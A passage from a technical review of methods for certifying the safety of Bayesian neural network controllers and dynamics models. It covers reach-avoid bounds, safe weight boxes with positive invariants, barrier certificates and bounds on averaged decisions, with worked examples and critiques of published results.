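The true probability of success from position 0 is about 0.996, so the bound of 0.8249 is loose. The noise factor explains a little of the gap, but most of it arises because the method requires each weight to work from every point in a cell, including both ends of B. Splitting B in half raises the bound with one step left to 0.936 in both halves, and the final bound for A to 0.875.

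### New weights at every step

The figure of 0.996 assumes that the vehicle gets a new w at each step. So does the recursion, because it averages over the whole posterior every time. Wicker and colleagues state this assumption in a remark and describe it as common in the literature.

But a real vehicle's dynamics don't change from one step to the next. The posterior describes uncertainty about a single unknown system, which suggests drawing one w and keeping it for the whole trajectory. In the example, this lowers the probability of success when starting from position 0 to about 0.974, making failure roughly seven times as likely. The risk rises because a vehicle that moves too slowly on the first step now does so on the second as well, whereas with a new draw at each step, a longer step usually follows a short one.

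Drawing a new network at each step can give a lower or higher success probability than keeping one network throughout. If two networks are equally probable, and one always leads to a safe step and the other always to a crash, keeping one network gives a success probability of 0.5 over any number of steps, whereas new draws give 0.25 after two steps and about 0.001 after ten. The order reverses if one network predicts a drift of 1 cm to the left per step, the other predicts 1 cm to the right, and the vehicle must be within 1.5 cm of the centre after two steps. New draws cancel half the time, which gives 0.5, but a single network always leaves the vehicle 2 cm off, which gives zero. A certificate of 0.5, though correct for new draws, would therefore be badly wrong for a system with fixed dynamics.

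*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) describes two ways to choose a network when planning with a collection of them. TS1 picks a network at random at each step, while TS∞ keeps the same one throughout, which reflects the assumption that the true dynamics don't change.

Most of the evidence on how much this matters comes from Gaussian processes, another way of learning a distribution over functions. Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, found that treating successive evaluations of the model as independent can cause significant errors and make predictions look too certain. Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, call the independence assumption in earlier work incorrect. A survey, *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in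 model predictive control* (2025), warns that ignoring the correlations between evaluations can severely degrade the uncertainty estimates, depending on the system.

Feedback should reduce the problem, since a controller can correct the vehicle's course when it drifts, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. A certified bound for fixed weights would need weight boxes that pass the check at every step of the trajectory, and the recursion can't provide them because it treats each step separately.

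### Choosing better actions

The recursion can also be used to improve a controller. When it reaches a cell at step k, it has already computed the values for step k + 1, so it can compare several actions and keep the one with the highest bound. This is dynamic programming, the standard way to solve multi-step decision problems by working backwards from the last step.

In the invented example, suppose the controller can push the vehicle forward by an extra 1. From A with one step left, w must then be between 1.1 and 1.9 instead of between 2.1 and 2.9, so the bound rises from 0.0081 to 0.8815. With two steps left, pushing straight for the goal also gives 0.8815, which is higher than 0.8249.

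The certificate is valid for any controller, so a poor choice of action only lowers the bound. The action can therefore be chosen approximately. Wicker and colleagues divide the range of actions into a grid and, for each action, average the worst next-step value over 250 networks drawn from the posterior. These averages have sampling error, and the highest of many such estimates tends to be too high. They can still be used to choose the action, but the certificate must then come from the full calculation for that action.

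Trying every action becomes too slow when actions have many dimensions. The alternative is to train a neural network controller for each time step. The training objective favours predicted next states that are close to cells with high bounds and far from cells with low ones, and it considers the worst starting point in a small neighbourhood. The 2021 paper trained its network controllers more directly, using gradient methods to increase the differentiable bound along with the ordinary reward.

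### Pucks, cars and hovercraft

The 2021 experiments used simulated vehicles and BNNs with one hidden layer, of 64 neurons in the three cases below. Wicker and colleagues compared the certified bounds with the success rate in 100 simulated trajectories, for starting states near the goal. "Improved" means after choosing actions to raise the bound:

| Vehicle and task | State dimensions | Simulated | Certified | Simulated, improved | Certified, improved |
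|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puck, no obstacles | 4 | 0.738 | 0.444 | 0.986 | 0.960 |
| Car, zigzag course | 3 | 1.00 | 0.786 | 1.00 | 0.855 |
| Hovercraft, no obstacles | 5 | 1.00 | 0.668 | 1.00 | 0.971 |

The puck's original controller often failed because it didn't push hard enough in one direction. Optimising the bound corrected this, improving actual performance as well as the certificate. The bounds could be much looser further from the goal. When an obstacle stood between the puck and the goal, the region directly behind the obstacle got a bound of zero, although simulated pucks starting there reached the goal safely.

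These certificates depend on a Gaussian posterior and on unions of weight boxes. The code released in 2020 removed overlaps from such unions incorrectly, so the certified figures warrant some caution.

The journal version concentrates on a puck with two position and two velocity dimensions, with a time limit of 50 steps. The BNN had 50 hidden neurons, and its posterior was a list of HMC samples, so the method needed no weight boxes. The results for three layouts were:

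| Layout | Controller | Simulated success | Average certified bound | Share of cells with a bound above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle | learned | 0.789 | 0.212 | 0.639 |
| One obstacle | improved | 0.94 | 0.789 | 0.808 |
| Three obstacles | learned | 0.805 | 0.192 | 0.484 |
| Three obstacles | improved | 0.94 | 0.597 | 0.624 |
| Zigzag | learned | 0.815 | 0.189 | 0.193 |
| Zigzag | improved | 1.00 | 0.710 | 0.910 |

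The bounds rose by a factor of three to four. The article's introduction gives a factor of eight to nine, which these results don't support. Simulated success also improved, probably because the original training only penalised closeness to obstacles, while the new controller treats hitting one as failure.

Some of the averages are hard to reconcile with the method. With four state dimensions and η = 0.99, the noise factor is 0.99⁴, or 0.961, so no cell outside the goal can have a bound above 0.961. The article says that the improved controller's average of 0.789 for one obstacle counts uncertified cells as zeros. If so, the certified cells average 0.976, and at least two fifths of them would have to be in the goal. The averages may instead leave out the uncertified cells, in which case the average over all cells would be about 0.64, or the code may handle noise differently.

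Training the BNN and the first controller took about 10 minutes. Certification took 6 hours and choosing better actions took 8, on 90 logical processor cores.

For the learned controller in the one-obstacle layout, a variational posterior gave an average bound of 0.399, nearly twice the 0.212 from HMC. Wicker and colleagues attribute the difference to the variational posterior's uncertainty, which was five to ten times smaller in their plots. Simulated success was only slightly higher, at 0.832 against 0.789, so most of the extra certified safety probably reflects a more confident model rather than a safer system. After the controllers were improved, the bounds were close, at 0.762 for variational inference and 0.789 for HMC.

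The bounds were at first lower for deeper networks. With 12 neurons per layer, the average bound over half of the one-obstacle layout was 0.811 for one layer, 0.763 for two and 0.621 for three. Sampling more networks took only 1.5 times as long and raised the three-layer average to 0.867, so the drop with depth was at least partly due to too few samples.

### More dimensions and longer horizons

The number of cells limits the method more than the size of the network does. With m intervals in each of n dimensions, there are mⁿ cells, and the algorithm must bound each one at each of N steps. The puck's grid in the first two layouts was 35 × 35 × 5 × 5, or 30,625 cells, so a horizon of 50 steps requires about 1.5 million bounds. Trying 100 actions in each cell raises that to about 150 million. With ten intervals per dimension, a system with eight dimensions would have 100 million cells, and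 one with 23 would have 10²³.

The 2021 abstract mentions problems of more than 10 dimensions. The largest is a simulated car with 23 state and 2 control dimensions, for which Wicker and colleagues certified only that the next action wouldn't move it away from the goal. The journal version reports a bound of about 0.5 for a 48-dimensional puck and tests BNNs with up to 1,000 hidden neurons, but again for one step at a time. One partial remedy is to divide only the dimensions that matter for safety. In the 2021 experiments, they did this for the car and a rolling robot, leaving out variables such as the direction of the car's main sensor.

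Smaller cells make the bounds tighter, as splitting B did in the example, but halving the width of every cell in each of four dimensions multiplies the number of cells by 16.

Losses also build up over time, because each step multiplies the previous bound by the noise factor and by the share of the posterior that passes the check. For the puck, the noise factor alone limits the bound to 0.67 for a cell that needs ten steps and to 0.13 for one that needs fifty. So the high averages must come mostly from cells only a few steps from the goal, even though up to 50 steps are allowed. Raising η to 0.9999 would lift the limit for a fifty-step cell to 0.98. But the method would then have to allow for noise of up to 3.9σ instead of 2.6σ, so each box of next states would be wider and touch more bad cells.

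Guarantees for learned dynamics are still hard to obtain, even for networks without a posterior over their weights. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, Shen and Chou (2026) say that existing tools for these ordinary networks are often too conservative, or too slow for a robot that plans while it moves.

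## 2021–2023: certifying Bayesian controllers over unlimited time

A BNN can also choose a system's actions instead of predicting their effects. Lechner and colleagues studied this case in 2021. They assume that the system itself is known exactly and has no randomness:

x_(t+1) = F(x_t, u_t), with u_t = π_w(x_t).

Here x is the state, u is the action, F describes how the system moves, and π_w is the controller network with weights w. The controller draws new weights from the posterior at each step. Wicker and colleagues' reach-avoid probability covers a fixed number of steps, whereas Lechner and colleagues wanted to prove that the system never reaches an unsafe state, however long it runs.

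### Why a high probability per step is not enough

If each draw of the weights is safe with probability 0.999 and a single unsafe draw causes a crash, the probability of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. At ten decisions a second, 1,000 steps take less than two minutes. After 10,000 steps the probability is about 0.00005, and it tends to zero as the number of steps grows.

Drawing the weights once and keeping them would hold the probability of safety at 0.999 for the whole journey. Lechner and colleagues consider even that insufficient, because about a thousand in a million vehicles would be unsafe.

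A better posterior doesn't remove the problem, because a Gaussian posterior gives some probability to every region of weights, however extreme. There is nearly always a small chance of a dangerous action, so Lechner and colleagues call BNNs unsafe by default. Their benchmarks limit the size of each action, so a disaster may take several bad draws in a row, but it can still happen.

They solve this by changing the controller. They look for a box of weights around the posterior mean, with each weight between μ_i − ε and μ_i + ε, such that the system stays safe forever if every draw comes from the box. The deployed controller then uses rejection sampling, discarding any draw outside the box and trying again.

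In an invented example, a vehicle's distance x from the centre of its lane changes by u at each step, and the controller sets u = −0.5x + w. The only random weight is w, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. The next position is therefore 0.5x + w. The vehicle starts within 0.6 of the centre, and any distance of 1.2 or more is unsafe.

If every w is smaller than 0.6 in size, which is 3 standard deviations, the vehicle can never get to 1.2, because 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.6 is exactly 1.2. With the full posterior, the risk depends on how the controller draws w:

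- If it draws w once and keeps it, the vehicle drifts towards 2w and fails with probability 0.0027.
- If it draws a new w at each step, the long-run probability of being outside the lane is only about 0.0000002 per step. But the risk accumulates, passing 0.0027 after about 13,000 steps, and failure is eventually certain.

Multiplying the posterior mass of the safe weights over many steps gives a valid lower bound on the probability of survival, but the bound can be extremely loose. Here the box of safe weights has a posterior mass of 0.9973, so the bound for 1,000 steps is 0.9973¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.07, while the actual probability of survival is 0.9998. Most draws outside the box are harmless because the next draw usually brings the vehicle back.

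### Positive invariants

Simulation can't prove safety over unlimited time, since every simulation stops. Lechner and colleagues instead look for a set of states that the system can't leave. For a given weight box, a safe positive invariant is a set of states with three properties:

- It contains every initial state.
- It contains no unsafe state.
- From any state in the set, every network in the box leads to another state in the set.

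If such a set exists, the system starts inside it and stays inside it at every later step. In the lane example with a margin of 2 standard deviations, w lies between −0.4 and 0.4. The interval from −0.8 to 0.8 is then a safe positive invariant, because 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.8.

The third property covers every network in the box at every step, so the proof holds whether the controller redraws its weights, keeps them or switches between sets of weights. The reach-avoid certificates of the previous section hold only if the controller draws new weights at each step. If the action is a single number, the proof also covers a controller that averages the actions of several networks from the box. At any state, the actions of the networks in the box form an unbroken interval, so the average is the action of some network in the box.

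### Learning an invariant

Nobody can write the invariant by hand for a real controller, so Lechner and colleagues train a second, ordinary network h to represent it. A state x belongs to the candidate set if h(x) ≥ 0. Training starts with sampled initial states, which should be inside the set, and sampled unsafe states, which should be outside it. The algorithm can also run simulations from random states and label each state by whether its simulation reached an unsafe state.

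A verifier then checks the three properties. If one fails, the verifier returns a counterexample, which the algorithm adds to the training data before training h again. A counterexample to the first or second property is a single state with a wrong label. A counterexample to the third is a pair (x, x′), where x is inside the set and some network in the box leads from x to x′, which is outside. The penalty for such a pair disappears if training changes the set so that it excludes x or includes x′.

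The loop ends when the verifier finds no more violations or time runs out. Wrong labels from the simulations can slow the search, but they can't produce a false certificate, because the verifier accepts only a set that has all three properties. If time runs out, the published algorithm returns "Unsafe", but a safe positive invariant may still exist.

To find the largest safe box, the algorithm starts with a small ε and raises it until the search fails.

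### Checking it with mixed-integer programming

The verifier uses mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which solves systems of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU is not linear, but one extra variable δ that is either 0 or 1 makes it fit. If the ReLU's input a lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output z satisfies

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ uδ, z ≤ a − l(1 − δ).

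Setting δ = 1 forces z = a, and setting δ = 0 forces z = 0.

Uncertain weights add a difficulty. Batten and colleagues say that MILP can't be used directly on BNNs, because the weights are unknowns too and multiplying them layer by layer produces polynomial terms. Lechner and colleagues get around this by removing the weights from the problem. A hidden neuron's output z is never negative after a ReLU, so if a weight lies between m − ε and m + ε, its product with z lies between

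(m − ε)z and (m + ε)z.

Both limits are linear in z. Each value between them corresponds to some weight in the interval, and each weight occurs in only one product. The constraints therefore describe exactly the outputs that networks in the box can produce, without the overestimation of interval bound propagation (IBP). For the network with two hidden neurons in the section on the 2020 method, IBP gave an output range of ±0.3, while these constraints give the true range of ±0.11. Inputs can be negative, and a negative input swaps the two limits, so the first layer needs additional variables to separate positive from negative values.

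To check the third property, the solver looks for a state inside the candidate set that some network in the box sends outside the set. It either finds such a state or proves that none exists.

The number of possible ReLU states limits this check too. In the pendulum benchmark below, the controller has 16 hidden neurons and h has 12, and the solver must evaluate h at both x and x′. That makes at least 40 ReLUs, with about a trillion combinations of states. Solvers can rule out most of these combinations in large groups, but Batten and colleagues say the method works only for small networks.

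MILP also requires piecewise-linear activations, such as ReLU, and piecewise-linear dynamics. Other solvers accept nonlinear dynamics but scale even worse.

### Benchmarks and box sizes

Lechner and colleagues tested three simulated systems: an unstable linear system with two state variables, an inverted pendulum with two, and a collision-avoidance task with three. For the pendulum, they replaced the curved part of the dynamics with straight segments. They trained two BNNs for each task, one with random weights in every layer and one with random weights only from the second layer on. The largest margins they could prove safe, in posterior standard deviations, were:

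| System | Random weights | Without simulated labels | Time | With simulated labels | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | from second layer | 1.5 | 569 s | 2 | 760 s |
| Linear system | all | 0.5 | 6 s | 0.5 | 96 s |
| Pendulum | from second layer | 2 | 220 s | 2 | 40 s |
| Pendulum | all | 0.2 | 1,729 s | 1.5 | 877 s |
| Collision avoidance | from second layer | none | – | 2 | 154 s |
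| Collision avoidance | all | none | – | 1.5 | 225 s |

Counterexamples were essential. Without retraining on them, the search succeeded for only one of the six controllers, with a margin of 0.2.

The collision task is a weak test of safety over unlimited time. The intruder starts five steps away and comes one step closer each time, so the danger is soon over. (The paper's appendix places the unsafe states at the starting distance as well, which must be a slip, because some initial states would then already be crashes.)

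Small margins remove much of the BNN's randomness. If each weight must stay within 0.5 standard deviations of its mean, its remaining standard deviation is 0.28 times the original, compared with 0.88 times for a margin of 2. Rejection sampling is still practical for a narrow box if the posterior is mean-field, because the controller can redraw each weight separately. With a margin of 0.5, this takes an average of 2.6 tries per weight, whereas redrawing the whole weight vector until it lands in the box could take longer than the age of the universe.

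A random controller is harder to certify than a single network with the mean weights, but Lechner and colleagues see a use for it in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns from rewards by trial and error and has to vary its actions to discover better ones. They sketch a procedure that collects experience using only weights from the safe box, improves the mean weights, and moves them back into the box if they have left it. The new mean is then safe, but the box around it needs a new proof. They did not test this procedure.

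### Safe actions first, then safe weights

Zeng, Yang and colleagues (*Safety Verification of Nonlinear Systems with Bayesian Neural Network Controllers*, 2023) first work out which actions are safe in each state, without considering the BNN's full distribution. They then look for weights that keep the controller's output among those actions. Their method covers continuous-time systems, including nonlinear ones.

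The safe actions form a band around a polynomial p(x), which they fit to the network with the mean weights:

p(x) − γ ≤ u ≤ p(x) + γ.

In the lane example, p(x) would be −0.5x and γ could be any value below 0.6. A poor fit leaves fewer weights inside the band but doesn't invalidate the proof.

To prove that the band is safe, Zeng and colleagues use a barrier certificate, a function B(x) that is at least zero on the initial states and negative on the unsafe ones. Wherever B is zero, every action in the band must make it increase, so the system can't cross into states where B is negative. The region where B(x) ≥ 0 therefore serves the same purpose as a positive invariant. A solver searches for a polynomial B and the widest band for which it can write these conditions as sums of squares, which can't be negative. The proof applies only while the system stays within a chosen domain of states.

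Once the band is fixed, the remaining question is whether all networks in a weight box keep their outputs inside it, for every state in the domain. This resembles the problem that Wicker and colleagues solved in 2020, except that the safe outputs now vary with the input. The algorithm again tries boxes around random draws, up to 5,000 of them, but it checks each box differently. It divides the domain into small blocks, each with a centre x_i and a radius r, and keeps the box if every block satisfies

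max |π_w(x_i) − p(x_i)| + L·r ≤ γ,

where the maximum covers all weights in the box and L limits how fast the difference can change with x.

Suppose γ is 0.5, the largest difference at the centre of a block is 0.3, and L is 4. A block with radius 0.04 passes because 0.3 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.46, which is below 0.5. A block with radius 0.06 fails because the total is 0.54, although smaller blocks might pass. Dividing each dimension into ten intervals produces ten million blocks in seven dimensions, and Zeng and colleagues name this division as the main obstacle to efficiency.

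The advantage is that one barrier certificate works for every box, so the safe weight set can grow piece by piece into an irregular shape. In the 2021 method, the verifier has to prove every invariant from scratch, but each new search starts from the previous invariant network and its counterexamples. Zeng and colleagues therefore overstate the limitation when they say that the method can't reuse its results for smaller boxes.

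The reduction also rejects some safe weights. The check covers the whole domain, so it rules out networks that leave the band only in states the system never visits.

### How much of the posterior is safe

Zeng and colleagues applied their method to the controllers that Lechner and colleagues had released. They compared the margins of boxes around the posterior mean, in standard deviations, and the posterior mass of the safe weights:

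| System | Random weights | Margin, 2021 | Mass, 2021 | Margin, 2023 | Mass of that box, 2023 | Mass of all boxes, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | from second layer | 2 | 0.45 | 2.0 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Linear system | all | 0.5 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 2.3 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| Pendulum | from second layer | 2 | 0.45 | 2.4 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Pendulum | all | 1.5 | 0.0000009 | 2.4 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
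| Collision avoidance | from second layer | 2 | 0.09 | 3.4 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Collision avoidance | all | 1.5 | 7.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.0 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

The 2023 margins are at least as wide as the 2021 margins in every case. The comparison is not exact, because the 2021 proofs cover discrete steps while the 2023 theory covers continuous motion. Lechner and colleagues also tried only a few values of ε.

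Zeng and colleagues then tested six nonlinear systems with two to seven state variables, again using controllers with 16 hidden neurons. The safe weights had a total probability mass between 0.95 and 0.98. For the largest system, a seven-dimensional model of a molecular network in slime-mould cells, the total was 0.95, compared with 0.58 for the single box around the mean.

The single-box figures are more reliable than the totals because they need only the product formula. The totals also depend on removing overlaps between boxes. For this step, Zeng and colleagues follow the 2020 method, whose released code overstates the total. They don't explain how they avoided the error, and at least one total looks doubtful. For the linear system with all weights random, a single-box mass of 0.12 at a margin of 2.3 implies 97 weights. Boxes of that width around 5,000 random draws would have a combined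 mass of only about 0.12 on average, even if all were safe and none overlapped, so reaching the total of 0.90 would take much wider boxes.

### A safe controller or a probable one

A safe weight set supports two guarantees. A controller that draws weights only from the set is certain to be safe, but it no longer follows the original posterior. If the controller keeps the original posterior and draws its weights once, the probability that it is safe is at least the posterior mass of the set, for example 0.95. If it draws new weights at each step, that lower bound falls from 0.95 to 0.006 after 100 steps.

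For a restricted controller, the mass therefore indicates how much of the BNN's original variety survives, not how safe the controller is. Zeng and colleagues use it this way. A box with mass 10⁻⁴¹ gives the same certainty of safety as one with mass 0.95. Losing variety matters if it was the reason for choosing a BNN, because the discarded weights may represent real uncertainty about which action is best.

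Certainty also depends on the model of the system, and neither method allows for random disturbances such as wind. Normally distributed disturbances have no upper limit, so with them no bounded positive invariant would exist, and one could prove only a probability of safety. In *Closed-loop Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks and Stochastic Control Systems*, a talk on this research, Lechner leaves the combination of a random controller and a random system to future work. Continuous-time proofs also have a gap in practice, because a digital controller holds each action until its next decision, and by then the action may lie outside the band for the new state.

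### Safe boxes without a posterior

The review *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) lists safe weight sets among the ways to make reinforcement learning safer. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) apply the idea to controllers that are not Bayesian, retraining them for a new task without losing their safety on the old one. They compute a large box of safe weights around the trained ones, with a separate width for each weight, and after every training step they move any weight that has left the box back to its edge. This is close to the procedure Lechner and colleagues sketched.

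Their proof needs no learned invariant, because the tasks take place on small grids. A rule marks every action that could lead directly to an unsafe state, and IBP proves that no network in the box selects a marked action in any state. The set of safe states is therefore a positive invariant.

In one task, an agent crosses a frozen lake with holes in the ice, and the holes then move. All the retraining methods learned the new layout. On the old layout, unrestricted retraining avoided the holes in 10% of episodes on average, and a standard method that only discourages large weight changes did so in 60%. Anisimov and colleagues' method avoided them in 100%, as the proof guarantees. On the largest grid, which was 8 × 8, the restriction slightly reduced performance on the new task. Larger networks may be harder, since *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) warns that IBP can be very loose even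 for networks of moderate size.

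## 2021–2023: bounding the averaged decision

A BNN in use normally averages the outputs of many networks drawn from its posterior to give one answer. P_safe describes a single drawn network, so it doesn't establish whether the averaged answer is safe. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers developed three methods for certifying that answer directly.

### The BNN's final answer

Wicker and colleagues define decision robustness using the same kind of specification (T, S) as P_safe. A BNN is decision-robust if its final answer ŷ(x) is in S for every x in T. Unlike P_safe, which is a probability, decision robustness is a yes-or-no property.

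The final answer depends on how one scores mistakes. In regression the usual score is the squared error, and the best single answer is then the mean output:

ŷ(x) = E[f_w(x)].

In classification, if all mistakes cost the same, the best answer is the class with the largest mean softmax probability:

ŷ(x) = the class i that maximises E[σ_i(f_w(x))],

where σ_i is the softmax probability of class i. If missing a disease costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the best answer is "disease" whenever its mean probability exceeds 0.1.

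Nobody can compute these averages exactly for every x in T, so all three methods bound them. A method certifies the decision if its lower bound for the correct class exceeds its upper bound for every other class. A lower bound above 0.5 is enough on its own, because the other classes' averages then sum to less than 0.5.

### Neither property implies the other

Suppose there are two classes, and 60% of the networks give class A a probability of 0.51 while the other 40% give it 0.01. P_safe for the specification "A scores highest" is 0.6, but the mean probability of A is only 0.31, so the BNN predicts B. This can happen even when P_safe is high. If 97% of the networks give A a probability of 0.51 and the rest give it 0, the mean is 0.495 and the BNN still predicts B.

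In regression, half the networks might output +10 and the other half −10. Their mean output, 0, lies in the safe set [−1, 1], but no single network's output does, so this BNN is decision-robust even though its P_safe is zero.

If P_safe is exactly 1 and linear constraints describe S, decision robustness follows, because an average of points that all satisfy a linear constraint satisfies it too. Without linear constraints, decision robustness can fail, as when the car averages a swerve to the left with one to the right and hits the obstacle.

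If the networks that favor A have a total probability p below 1, the size of their leads matters. Suppose each of them puts A ahead of every rival by at least m. The remaining networks can reduce the mean lead by at most 1 − p, so A still wins if p·m is greater than 1 − p. For p = 0.97, this guarantee requires a lead of more than 0.031, and the lead in the example was 0.02. Regression has no such rule if outputs are unbounded, because 0.1% of the networks can shift the mean by 10 if they output 10,000.

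Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, argue that P_safe is stricter than practice requires, because BNNs predict by averaging. They compare it with the pointwise probability of safety, which P_safe cannot exceed. The comparison does not hold for the class predicted by averaging, as the 97% example shows. P_safe remains the right measure for a system that draws one network and keeps it.

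### Worst cases weighted by mass

Wicker and colleagues reuse the weight boxes of 2020. For each box J_i, bound propagation gives a number a_i that is no higher than the probability of class c for any network in the box and any input in T. If the boxes don't overlap, the mean probability of class c is at least

Σ P(J_i) · a_i + σ^L · (1 − Σ P(J_i)),

where σ^L is the lowest value the output can take. The last term assumes the worst for all the posterior mass outside the boxes. The upper bound has the same form, with the highest value in each box and the highest conceivable output, σ^U. For softmax probabilities, σ^L is 0 and σ^U is 1.

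Suppose two boxes hold 0.6 and 0.3 of the posterior. The probability of the correct class lies between 0.8 and 0.95 in the first box and between 0.5 and 0.7 in the second. The lower bound is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.63. The upper bound, which counts the remaining 0.1 of the posterior in full, is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.88. Since 0.63 is above 0.5, the decision is certified throughout T.

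Unlike the calculation of P_safe, the algorithm discards no boxes, so a few bad networks in a wide box lower its contribution but don't reduce it to zero. The posterior is still hard to cover, though. The gap between the two bounds is at least the uncovered mass, which is close to 1 in a network with many weights unless the margins are wide.

The bound also loses accuracy because it takes the worst input separately for each box. The first section described ten equally probable networks, each failing at a different one of ten inputs. Suppose each network gives the correct class a probability of 0 at its own bad input and 1 at the others. The mean is then 0.9 and the decision is right at every input. But every network has an input where its probability is 0, so the weight-box bound is 0. Checking the ten inputs one at a time would give the correct value of 0.9.

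### An infinite term in regression

Wicker and colleagues say that the bound for regression follows in the same way, with the identity function in place of softmax. But the output of a regression network is usually unbounded, so σ^L is −∞ and σ^U is +∞. Under a Gaussian posterior, finitely many bounded boxes always leave some mass uncovered, so the last term is infinite, however small that mass is.

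A network with two weights shows the problem:

f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x), with x between 0 and 1.

Let w₁ be normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and let w₂ be normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The true mean output is about 2.008x, so it never exceeds about 2.008. A box extending 3 standard deviations on either side of each mean contains 99.5% of the posterior, and the outputs inside it range from −2.5 to 12.5. Smaller boxes would narrow that range, but the remaining 0.5% would still make both bounds infinite.

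The two regression case studies in the paper certify P_safe, which avoids the issue. For the mean, a list of HMC samples works because it leaves no probability mass uncovered. Limiting the network's output to a fixed range would also work, though it would change the model slightly.

Wicker and colleagues also bound the median, which is the prediction that minimizes expected absolute error. This bound stays finite even if the outputs from the uncovered part of the posterior are extreme, as long as that part has mass below 0.5. Suppose three boxes each hold 0.3 of the posterior and their outputs are at least 1, 2 and 3. Even if the outputs from the uncovered 0.1 are at −∞, at most 0.4 of the posterior gives an output below 2, so the median is at least 2.

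The published decision bounds are for classifiers. For collision-avoidance networks with 125 hidden neurons, the average gap between the upper and lower bounds was 0.08 for variational inference and 0.11 for HMC. The time to compute the bounds averaged about 0.5 seconds for variational inference and 0.07 seconds for HMC.

The gap of 0.08 doesn't fit the stated settings of five boxes with a margin of 2.5 standard deviations. With 1,000 weights, the best possible box of that width holds about 0.000004 of the posterior, and Wicker and colleagues count roughly 5,000 weights. Five such boxes would leave nearly all the mass uncovered, so the gap would be close to 1. The fault may be related to the one that Batten and colleagues found in the 2020 code. The HMC figure doesn't have this problem.

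### Multipliers that are functions

Berrada and colleagues treat the network as a chain of random steps and bound each step separately, instead of dividing up the weights. Let x₀ be the input, x₁ the values entering the hidden layer's activation, and x₂ the output. They seek an upper bound on the mean of some function c(x₂), such as the probability of a wrong class minus that of the correct one. If that bound is below zero, the correct class has a higher mean probability than the wrong one for every input in T.

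Take any two functions λ₁ and λ₂. Adding and subtracting them changes nothing:

E[c(x₂)] = E[c(x₂) − λ₂(x₂)] + E[λ₂(x₂) − λ₁(x₁)] + E[λ₁(x₁)].

An average can't exceed the largest value, so E[c(x₂)] is at most the sum of three maxima:

- the largest value of c(x₂) − λ₂(x₂) over all possible outputs x₂
- the largest value of E[λ₂(x₂) | x₁] − λ₁(x₁) over all possible x₁
- the largest value of E[λ₁(x₁) | x₀] over all inputs x₀ in T.

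The bound holds for any λ₁ and λ₂, so a poor choice makes it loose but never wrong. Each maximum involves at most one random layer, so computing it is much easier than solving the original problem.

The technique generalises Lagrangian duality, a standard optimisation method that replaces each constraint with a penalty, normally weighted by a number called a multiplier. Here the constraints link probability distributions, with one constraint for every possible value of a layer, so the multipliers become functions.

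Setting both functions to zero gives the worst possible value of c, which ignores the probabilities. The ideal choice is λ₂ = c, with λ₁(x₁) equal to the mean of c(x₂) given x₁. The first two maxima are then zero and the third is exactly the quantity wanted. Computing this λ₁ for a deep network is as hard as the original problem, so Berrada and colleagues mostly use linear functions, whose coefficients they adjust by gradient descent. The search can be approximate, but the final evaluation must be exact or an overestimate.

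In the two-weight network, c is the output itself. Choosing λ₂ = c removes the first maximum, and λ₁(x₁) = θx₁ leaves

max [2 · ReLU(x₁) − θx₁] + max [θx].

If w₁ stays within 3 standard deviations of its mean, x₁ lies between −0.5 and 2.5. The best coefficient is θ = 5/3, which gives an upper bound of 2.5. The true maximum is about 2.008, and the single weight box gave 12.5 before counting the uncovered mass.

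The linear multiplier works here by placing a straight line above the ReLU curve and evaluating it at the mean of x₁. The paper's own illustration uses the same method to bound the mean of e^(−X), where X is a normal variable with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, truncated to [0, 1]. Berrada and colleagues give an upper bound of 0.37, which is too low because the true mean is 0.61. They used 1 as the mean of X, but truncation lowers it to 0.54, which gives a correct bound of 0.66. The mistake does not affect the general theorem.

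### Cutting off the posterior

The method needs bounded activations. In the two-weight network, if x₁ could take any value, 2 · ReLU(x₁) − θx₁ would have no maximum for any θ, so the bound would be infinite. Berrada and colleagues therefore cut off each weight's normal distribution at 3 standard deviations.

*BNN-DP* argues that a cut-off at 3 standard deviations leaves out most of the posterior in all but small networks. In a BNN with two hidden layers of 48 neurons, only 0.1% of weight vectors have every weight within that range. A cut-off at 5 standard deviations keeps more than 99.8% of them, but it widens the range of activations and so loosens the bound.

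The objection is correct for the original posterior, but a developer can avoid it by deploying the truncated posterior, which means redrawing any weight that falls outside its interval. The certificate then applies exactly to the deployed BNN. Redrawing happens about once in 370 draws and shrinks the spread of each weight by only about 1.3%, so the predictions should barely change. Monte Carlo dropout needs no cut-off because each weight is either zero or a fixed value.

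The softmax function causes a separate difficulty. To maximise the final term exactly, the algorithm considers whether each class score is at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, which gives 3^d cases for d classes. A cluster of processors can handle the 59,049 cases for ten classes in milliseconds, but a hundred classes would give about 5 × 10⁴⁷ cases.

### Certified digits and unfamiliar images

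Berrada and colleagues tested the BNNs for handwritten digits from the 2020 paper, with the posterior cut off at 3 standard deviations. They compared their method with linear bound propagation (LBP) alone, which in effect checks one weight box that contains the entire truncated posterior. The percentages of 500 test images certified were:

| Hidden layers | Change per pixel | LBP alone | With functional multipliers |
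|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 128 neurons | 0.025 | 67.0 | 77.2 |
| 1 × 256 | 0.025 | 66.2 | 76.4 |
| 1 × 512 | 0.025 | 60.2 | 74.6 |
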